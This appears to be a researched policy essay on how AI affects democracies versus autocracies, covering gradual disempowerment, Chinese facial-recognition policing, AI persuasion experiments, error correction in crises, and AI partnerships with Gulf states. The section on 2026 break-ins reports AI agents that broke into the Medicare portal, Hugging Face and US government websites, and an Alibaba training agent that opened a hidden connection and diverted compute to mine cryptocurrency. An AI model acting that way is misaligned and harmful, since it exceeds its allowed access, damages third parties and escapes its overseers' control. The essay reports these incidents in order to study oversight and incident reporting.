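In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the state without anyone plotting to take it from them. They argue that people influence the state deliberately, for example by voting, and also because the state cannot function without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no government has ever managed without it. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. They think this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

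AI could reverse that pressure through a series of sensible decisions. A ministry might automate benefit claims to save money, and a court might use AI to clear a backlog. Legislators might ask it to draft bills, then to explain existing law. Governments that held back would worry about falling behind their rivals. In the milder version, public services improve, crime falls and elections continue, but voters and politicians decide less and less. In the worst version, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a security risk.

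Courts can try the people responsible for a failed coup, but gradual disempowerment has no particular date or culprit, and there may be no single decision that an opposition party could promise to reverse. V-Dem's index could also miss it, because a country might keep clean elections, independent courts and a high score while its elected politicians left most real decisions to software that few people understood.

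To replace lost wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them. *Position* recommends passing an AI tax early, before governments lose their reason to care. Kulveit and colleagues want limits on what AI can own and decide, along with stronger democratic institutions, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

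*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people lose their influence assume AI progress will continue without interruption. It might not, because AI development needs investment, electricity and political support, which a country in serious social trouble might struggle to provide.

Pensioners also pose a difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners live in societies where other people still staff the courts, the police and the polling stations, so their example is much less reassuring about the automation of the state itself than about the loss of jobs.

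### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The closest thing to a direct test of these ideas comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition helps the police prevent unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. When unrest rose in an area, its police bought more of the technology the next quarter.

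It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest also buy more AI. To address this, the researchers identified weather conditions that made local unrest more likely when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and compared how areas responded. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police had one standard deviation more AI. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half.

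Cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made none either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments buying more technology. But the estimate is imprecise, and its simplest version is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about half.

The study also offers some evidence that AI can replace enforcers. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrols. Beraja and colleagues did not examine whether officers had ever refused orders, so the finding shows that AI reduced the need for police, but not that it removed a check.

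Companies also benefited from supplying AI for repression. Within two years of winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products, an increase of almost half. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its population may therefore strengthen its AI industry, which would make a democratic lead harder to keep.

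Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and they did not study a democracy. The same software might suppress protest just as well in a democratic country, unless a court banned it or voters objected. The data also predate the language models that could take over officials' work, so they are mostly evidence about surveillance.

### How well AI persuades

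An elected leader usually has more to gain from winning arguments than from breaking up protests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI changes people's minds. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people in total. In the first, participants rated their support for a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, then rated their support again.

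AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did. It also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although they included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters who returned after eight hours of coaching, including practice against the same AI, still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under those limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when a persuader was making things up.

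In the last experiment, AI tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised average donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, there was no detectable effect on donations. A government using AI this way would have to keep reaching people, including many who would never volunteer for a 14-minute political conversation.

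The experiments do not show whether AI would help governments more than their opponents. Participants heard from one side at a time, and the researchers did not measure votes. Hackenburg and colleagues think that whoever can afford the best systems could gain influence, as could the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small campaigns compete with rich ones. The government and its opponents would probably both have good persuasive AI in a democracy with several suppliers, but the government of a closed autocracy could deny it to its critics.

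### Can the checks use AI too?

Courts, auditors and journalists could use AI against the governments they watch. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers started Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, flagged suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. Much more capable systems could now read a ministry's contracts or an agency's surveillance records in full. The American surveillance court has no investigators, but if given access, it could use AI to check every search the FBI makes.

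Access is the harder part of oversight, because an AI auditor cannot examine a search that an agency never logged. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors, journalists and legislators from all the main parties to have the same AI for planning and analysis as the head of government. It would restrict military and hacking capabilities to fewer people, supervised by several bodies. Each additional holder adds some risk of leaks or theft, but the alternative is to leave those capabilities with one person or office.

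There is much less systematic evidence that AI strengthens oversight than that it helps with policing and persuasion. But if AI does strengthen oversight, that should favour democracies. A Chinese judge could use AI to read case files faster and still be unable to rule against the Communist Party.

Slow adoption could also protect existing checks. Ding's comparison with electricity suggests that armies may take decades to reorganise around AI, and soldiers and officials would keep their ability to refuse in the meantime. But some parts of government adopt technology faster than others. The Chinese police in Beraja's study responded to unrest with new purchases within a quarter. If police and intelligence agencies elsewhere move as quickly, they will be early to automate some of the jobs where refusal matters most. A war could also push an army into using systems it would have spent years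 testing in peacetime.

Competition between developers is another safeguard. If several companies have comparable systems, each can test the others' models for hidden loyalties, and an army can buy from more than one supplier. Forethought warns that merging American AI development into a single national project would remove much of this protection, though it could also improve security and ease the race between companies.

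Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to capture the state, but it is a weaker safeguard against the government itself. All the leading American developers are subject to the same president and laws, and when there are several of them, one company's refusal may not stop the state from getting what it wants. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

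### Does the gap between regimes shrink?

If AI erodes checks everywhere, how much regime type still matters depends on whether formal limits, such as court rulings and election laws, work without people to enforce them. Suppose a democracy's formal limits have a strength of 0.9 and an autocracy's 0.1, and automation removes three-quarters of people's capacity to refuse orders. If formal limits work on their own, the gap stays at 0.8. If they work only through people, both scores fall to a quarter, about 0.23 and 0.03, and the gap shrinks to 0.2. In that case neither country is safe, although the democracy's limits are still nine times as strong as the autocracy's.

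The second case seems closer to how governments work now. A judge's order has force because officials carry it out, and a president leaves office after losing an election partly because the people with guns expect him to. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a democracy could remain safer than an autocracy even if most of the protection disappeared.

Some limits could survive without much human enforcement. For instance, a weapons system might not work unless officials from two branches of government approved its use, or it might automatically send a record of every order to a court. Someone has to require such features before the system enters service. Democracies have an advantage here because their legislatures and courts can still impose rules on the executive, while nobody in a closed autocracy can impose them on a ruler who objects.

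The gap could even widen at first. An autocrat has a strong reason to replace officers who might turn on him with AI systems, and few legal obstacles to doing so. Democracies would then come under pressure to keep up, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, but that pressure would be mainly military. An enemy's drone army may justify automating air defences, but not the police, the tax office or the body that runs elections. A democracy that kept people in those jobs would preserve much of its advantage in protecting its own citizens.

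Any advantage democracies have in how they treat other countries would be harder to preserve. Voters are more likely to turn against a war when their relatives are dying in it. A democracy with an automated army could fight with few casualties of its own, so its leaders would have less to fear at the next election. People in the countries it attacked would then lose one of the few protections they get from the attacker being a democracy, even if its courts and elections still worked well.

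## Correcting errors against acting quickly

A well-meaning government might still approve a dangerous frontier model, miss signs that one is out of control, or enforce a rule that makes matters worse. Defenders of democracy argue that open societies find and fix such mistakes sooner. Defenders of strong central authority reply that a fast-moving danger calls for a government that can act without long debate. The best evidence for both claims comes from famines, nuclear accidents and epidemics.

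### Popper, Sen and the case for speed

In *From the archives* (Popper, 1988), an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper complained that political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule, when they should have asked how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was a constitution that lets a majority vote dismiss the government. He claimed only that nobody had invented a better way to limit the harm a bad ruler can do, not that majorities are usually right.

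Popper first set out this theory in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he also recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which governments make small changes, look for unintended results, and adjust. This works only if people are free to point out that a reform has failed.

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Governments can prevent famines fairly easily, for instance by creating public jobs so that the poorest can buy food, and elections and newspapers give them a strong reason to do so. China had neither opposition parties nor a free press during the famine of 1958–61, and its government left its disastrous farm policies uncorrected for three years while nearly 30 million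 people died.

China's leaders also lacked information. Local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, and Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in a 2015 study that rural areas producing more food per person had higher death rates during the famine. They attributed this to quotas that took the most grain from productive regions and could not adjust when harvests fell.

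*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenged Sen's claim by citing the food crisis of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, where the number of deaths remains disputed. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discussed Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, whose government harassed journalists but could not have kept a famine out of the newspapers. Sen's claim is hard to test if people disagree about whether such a country is a democracy.

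Sen himself pointed out a more important limit in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so the extra deaths exceeded those in the Chinese famine. Indian newspapers and voters responded to starvation but tolerated chronic hunger and poor health care. Democracies may likewise respond well to an AI attack on a hospital and badly to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

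Alexander Hamilton made the case for speed in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), arguing that one person could govern with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group could. Writers who favour centralised control of AI extend his argument from a single executive to a whole political system.

If a danger doubles every d days, a delay of T days multiplies it by 2^(T/d). T includes the time needed to notice the danger, report it, decide what to do and enforce the decision, and a day lost at any stage has the same effect. If an outbreak doubles every week, a government that notices it two weeks sooner than its neighbour but takes a week longer to act will face an outbreak half the size.

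### Where each kind of government has the advantage

The table divides the handling of a hazard into five steps. The judgements are rough, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Likely advantage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Democracies, slightly | Scientists, reporters and victims can publish what they find |
| Reporting upward | Democracies | Bad news has more routes to the top, and reporting it is safer |
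| Deciding | Unclear | Autocrats can decide faster, but more depends on one leader |
| Enforcing | Autocracies, for short periods | Fewer legal obstacles and less need for consent |
| Revising | Democracies | Critics can attack a failed policy and voters can remove its authors |

Democracies have only a small advantage in noticing errors because they also ignore warnings. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned that operators might make this mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

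Soviet specialists had a similar warning in 1983, when tests in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Nobody properly explained the danger to the plant's operators before one of its reactors exploded on 26 April 1986.

The two governments differed much more after the accidents. News agencies reported Three Mile Island within about five hours. The Soviet government took nearly three days to announce the Chernobyl accident, and by then a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within seven months of Three Mile Island, a presidential commission had criticised both the company and the regulator. Soviet officials mostly blamed Chernobyl's operators in 1986, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design only in 1992. Secrecy did not prevent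 every correction, since Soviet engineers made their other reactors safer in the meantime.

China's handling of the lung disease SARS shows both slow reporting and fast enforcement. The first known patient fell ill in November 2002, and China first officially reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) almost three months later. In April 2003 a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that officials were hiding cases in Beijing. The government then sacked the health minister and the city's mayor, and raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339 in one day. By July the WHO had declared the outbreak contained.

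China afterwards built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. Hospitals in Wuhan mostly did not use it to report the first cases of COVID-19 in December 2019, because local officials wanted to control the information. On 3 January 2020 police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and three days later they sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. In a 2020 modelling study, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut cases in China by 66 per cent, and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent.

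Democracies lost time too. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty Covid-19 test kits, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month.

### False figures and individual leaders

False reporting can continue for years without a crisis to expose it. Luis Martínez tested for it in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) by comparing reported economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night. Countries usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments cannot alter the satellite data. Martínez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so they would report growth of 2 per cent as about 2.7 per cent.

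Other differences between the economies might explain part of the gap. But Martínez found less sign of exaggeration in the parts of GDP that depend least on government information, as one would expect if officials were inflating the numbers. A government that rewards officials for good growth figures might also reward them for good AI safety results.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) measured how much individual leaders affect economic growth. Because countries often change leaders during economic trouble, the paper studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died, but there was no clear change after democratic leaders died. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

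An autocracy is therefore more of a gamble. A cautious ruler who understood AI might handle it better than a divided legislature, while a reckless one could do great damage before anyone stopped him. Because AI might cause a catastrophe, avoiding the worst leader probably matters more than having a chance of the best one.

### What COVID-19 showed about enforcement

Early studies of COVID-19 seemed to favour autocracies. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found that more democratic countries reported more deaths per person in the first 100 days of the pandemic. But reported deaths are a poor basis for comparison, because some governments test fewer people or hide deaths. Democracies also tend to have older populations and more international travel.

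Counting excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, avoids part of the problem. In 2022 the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Vageesh Jain and colleagues (2022) used estimates of this kind and found lower excess mortality in more democratic countries.

Pandemic death rates varied widely among both democracies and autocracies. Among democracies, the WHO estimated yearly excess deaths per 100,000 people at about 437 in Peru and 140 in the United States, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Among autocracies, the WHO's estimate for Russia was about 367, while Vietnam, a closed autocracy, reported only 35 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The Indian government disputed the WHO's estimate for India, which was about ten times the official count. India has long failed to register many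 deaths, so weak administration may account for more of that gap than concealment does.

Trust seems to explain differences in Covid-19 infection rates better than regime type does. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another. If the relationship was causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40 per cent. Measures of democracy showed no clear relationship with infections. Government orders work much better when people follow them willingly, which weakens the case that autocracies have an advantage in enforcement.

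China's later record shows the harm of revising a policy slowly. Strict lockdowns succeeded in keeping deaths very low through 2021. The government kept the lockdowns through most of 2022, while many older people still lacked a booster vaccination. It then dropped most restrictions in December, soon after rare public protests. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months. Their range was wide, about 0.7 to 4.4 million, but even the low end is far above the roughly 83,000 hospital deaths that China had reported by early February 2023.

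### The AI break-ins of 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are a small test of the same five steps in democracies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to trace the break-in at Medicare, the public health insurance programme. On 19 June, an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of evaluation and training runs, and it emailed the agency responsible on 10 September.

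The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in after nine days, and the public heard by 23 September. Of the 96 days between the break-in and its disclosure, OpenAI took about 54 to notice the break-in and 29 to report it, and the Australian government took 13. A government able to shut down a model within an hour would have saved very little of that time.

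HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. Telling Marles about the breach then would have been an easier way to report it, and Altman has faced criticism for not doing so.

The table compares the Medicare case with two others. The last column covers changes up to the start of December 2026.

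| Break-in | When | When the public learned | Binding change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 23 September (96 days) | None yet; Australian bill due in 2027 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (3 days after it ended) | None known |
| US Commerce Department and SEC websites | Mid-2026 | Late September (about 3 months) | None known |

Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, and OpenAI reported in its August incident report that on 20 July it had traced the attack to its own agents. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI did not notice the intrusions at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found them. These discoveries support Popper and Sen's view that outsiders need the freedom to look for mistakes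 and publish them.

Information can also get stuck inside a company, whatever the country's form of government. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. According to the report, managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The Soviet officials who failed to pass on a reactor's faults may have had a similar reason, since they also had targets to meet.

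Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI in October, within two weeks of the disclosure. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and supported a law on reporting incidents. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter, and that the company now monitored its training in real time. OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. If the company's own account is accurate, its reporting had become much faster before any new law required it.

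The press checked some of Kwon's testimony. He told the committee he did not think OpenAI had used AI to write its email to the Australian agency. According to HotNews.ro, The Guardian then reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that he plans compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose large penalties. His announcement on reporting goes further than the review's recommendation, which was only to "consider" a compulsory scheme, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government withheld the review's findings, although it released almost 100 pages of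 messages after a senator asked for them.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare break-in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The proposed rules might apply to similar incidents in future, including by making it an offence to fail to prevent an AI system's misconduct.

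### Inquiries and voluntary promises in the United States

The United States has responded with more inquiries than rules. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). He called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. Senators from both parties made inquiries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

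The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, three months after the attack (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. It also says that the FTC's chairman sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with helping American industry than regulating it. The FTC can compel companies to answer, but its chairman's two roles may give him conflicting incentives.

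On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. It encourages internal controls during training and an external auditor who would report to each company's own board. Görgen, a critic of the accord, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking its promises. The accord leaves it to the companies to report upward, which OpenAI had just failed to do.

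Some states have binding rules, but legislators passed them before the break-ins. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk, so a quiet break-in at a statistics portal might not qualify.

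Congress may do more under its new Democratic majorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' stated plans for investigating technology companies. A change of majority is the kind of correction Popper had in mind. But the political process was slower than the technology, since OpenAI's agents caused several more incidents between the Medicare break-in and the election.

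### What silence from China can tell us

Chinese developers have disclosed at least one incident of this kind. In a technical paper released at the end of December 2025, researchers connected with Alibaba reported that during training, an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside server and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's cloud firewall flagged the activity. The researchers disclosed the incident voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some of their own.

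Few disclosures could mean few incidents, since Chinese companies have much less compute and may run fewer agents with access to the open internet. A company might also miss an intrusion, as OpenAI did, or report it privately. Rules in force since November 2025 require Chinese network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are far shorter than those in California and New York, but officials do not have to publish the reports they receive.

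If a Chinese agent broke into an American or Australian company, the victim could announce it, as Hugging Face did. A Chinese victim might need official approval to do so. The lack of reported attacks abroad is therefore modest evidence that they are rare, but the lack of reports from inside China is much harder to interpret.

### When the first error cannot be undone

Popper's argument works only if people survive a mistake with their institutions intact. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to vote the government out. Smaller errors may also leave very little time to correct them. HeadTopics quotes an Australian minister's estimate that the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, which is less than a third of the time OpenAI's email sat unread.

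Governments have to guard against such dangers in advance, and democracies have no obvious advantage in doing so. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. An elected government may therefore neglect a danger its voters have not yet experienced.

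An autocrat can ignore the next election but may still punish people who urge caution. In the 1950s the Chinese hydrologist Chen Xing warned against building dams with too few gates to release floodwater, and lost his post for it. The Banqiao dam and dozens of others collapsed in a storm in August 1975, killing at least 26,000 people. Three Mile Island is a more encouraging example for democracies. The accident there did less harm than Chernobyl largely because the reactor had a strong containment building, which American regulators had required before any accident of that kind happened.

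The drug thalidomide shows that a government's caution does not always depend on whether it is democratic or authoritarian. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children after West Germany, Britain and other countries allowed its sale in the late 1950s. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Communist East Germany's expert committee did not approve it either. Regulators with the power to reject a drug protected people in both countries, while West Germany and Britain had no such regulator, though both were well-established democracies.

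Independent experts and courts can make a regulator of this kind more reliable in a democracy, because they can challenge its evidence before it approves anything. But this advantage does not yet extend to the riskiest stages of AI development, because neither the United States nor China requires a company to get approval before it trains a frontier model or tests one internally. Albanese's proposed regulator would oversee security throughout development and after release. However, the companies it most needs to oversee develop their models in the United States, so Australia would have to rely on American law or the companies' cooperation to prevent an error it could not reverse.

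## Partners that are neither democracies nor closed autocracies

A country without frontier developers can still gain influence over AI by hosting data centres, investing in developers or supplying chips. Several countries that do this are not democracies. The Gulf monarchies are closed autocracies that have changed little for decades. India, Turkey and Serbia hold contested elections that V-Dem does not consider free and fair, and they could become much more or less democratic within a few years.

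### Unfair elections that a government can lose

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in a 2002 article and developed it in a 2010 book of that name. In such a regime, elections are the main route to power, but the incumbent abuses the state to gain a large advantage. The opposition can campaign and sometimes wins, but the government has far more money and friendlier television stations, and it uses tax inspectors and prosecutors against its critics. V-Dem's category of electoral autocracy is broader and also includes countries such as Russia, where the opposition has no real chance.

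These regimes can move in either direction because the ruler has kept institutions that opponents can use. If he is about to lose an election, he can accept defeat or steal the election openly, but stealing it risks mass protests and a split among his own supporters. Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from the early 1990s to 2008. Fifteen became democracies and ten remained stable. In the other ten, rulers fell but their successors were not democratic. Countries with close ties to the West through trade, travel, education and media were most likely to democratise. Elsewhere, the outcome depended largely on how well organised the ruling party and security forces were.

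Taiwan and Serbia were among the fifteen that democratised, but Nord and colleagues now class Taiwan as a liberal democracy and Serbia as an electoral autocracy. Turkey has recently moved both towards and away from democracy. The opposition beat President Erdoğan's party in the 2024 local elections, and a year later the authorities jailed his strongest rival, Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. In India, Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 and has since relied on coalition partners.

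### Who belongs to the coalition

Anthropic describes the competition with China as one between democracies and authoritarian regimes. This is a fair description of advanced chipmaking, where the companies Anthropic credits are in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, all democracies. The money, energy and land for data centres come from a more mixed group of countries. Anthropic took investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. In a memo to staff that Wired published that July, Amodei accepted that raising money in the Gulf would probably enrich dictators, but he thought the capital would help the company stay at the frontier.

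Pax Silica, the US government's own coalition, began in December 2025 and aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories and notes that the founding declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, calls it a "real coalition of capabilities", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar joined in January 2026, when talks with Saudi Arabia were at an early stage. The European Union, Germany and Greece joined in June, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

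*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists twenty countries and the EU as members of the coalition. In V-Dem's 2025 data, fourteen of the countries are democracies, four (India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Singapore) are electoral autocracies, and two (Qatar and the UAE) are closed autocracies. Because of India's size, most people in the coalition live under autocratic governments.

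In November, ten participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. Four of them were autocracies: India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. The signatories declare a shared interest in "sovereignty, security, and prosperity" and propose five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text.

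The table covers some of the main partners. For several of them, the only conditions listed are the Pax Silica commitments, which are not legally binding.

| Partner | Regime type, 2025 | What it hosts or supplies | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | Most of the world's most advanced chips | Endorses Pax Silica without signing |
| Netherlands | Liberal democracy | Machines for making advanced chips | Pax Silica; limits on machine sales to China |
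| South Korea | Liberal democracy | Memory chips | Pax Silica |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Engineers, a large market, data centre sites | Pax Silica |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Data centres, chip factories, investment | Pax Silica |
| Philippines | Electoral autocracy | Minerals, a planned industrial hub | Pax Silica |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | Stargate UAE, energy, investment | Pax Silica; an end to AI ties with China; investment in American data centres |
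| Qatar | Closed autocracy | Investment, helium for chip factories | Pax Silica |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Planned data centres, investment | Chip licences with security and reporting rules |

Turkey and Serbia are not on the June list. Serbia has also bought surveillance cameras for Belgrade from China's Huawei, so it is hard to place in either camp.

### Stargate UAE and the chips for the Gulf

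The largest Gulf project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on a 26-square-kilometre site. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

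The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that the first advanced chips had reached the UAE by May 2026. In August, an executive at Khazna, which is building the campus, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and that customers would receive capacity in 2026 (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). Those buildings would provide a fifth of the first phase's capacity. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the work had progressed, and everything after the first phase was still only planned.

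In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Unnamed sources told Reuters that, because of the war, later phases of Stargate UAE will probably be spread across several sites, some of them underground, with air defences. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

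The United States has greatly loosened its export rules for the UAE. On 10 July, the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. The UAE had been in an export-control group with China and Yemen, but the department now treats it like South Korea, India and European countries. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (Hindustan Times) adds that G42 can buy freely for at least nine months, until about April 2027.

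Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, including Israel, which V-Dem classes as an electoral democracy. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its trade with the United States. Critics point to a third possible reason. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest. If the critics are right, weak checks in Washington helped an autocracy get the chips.

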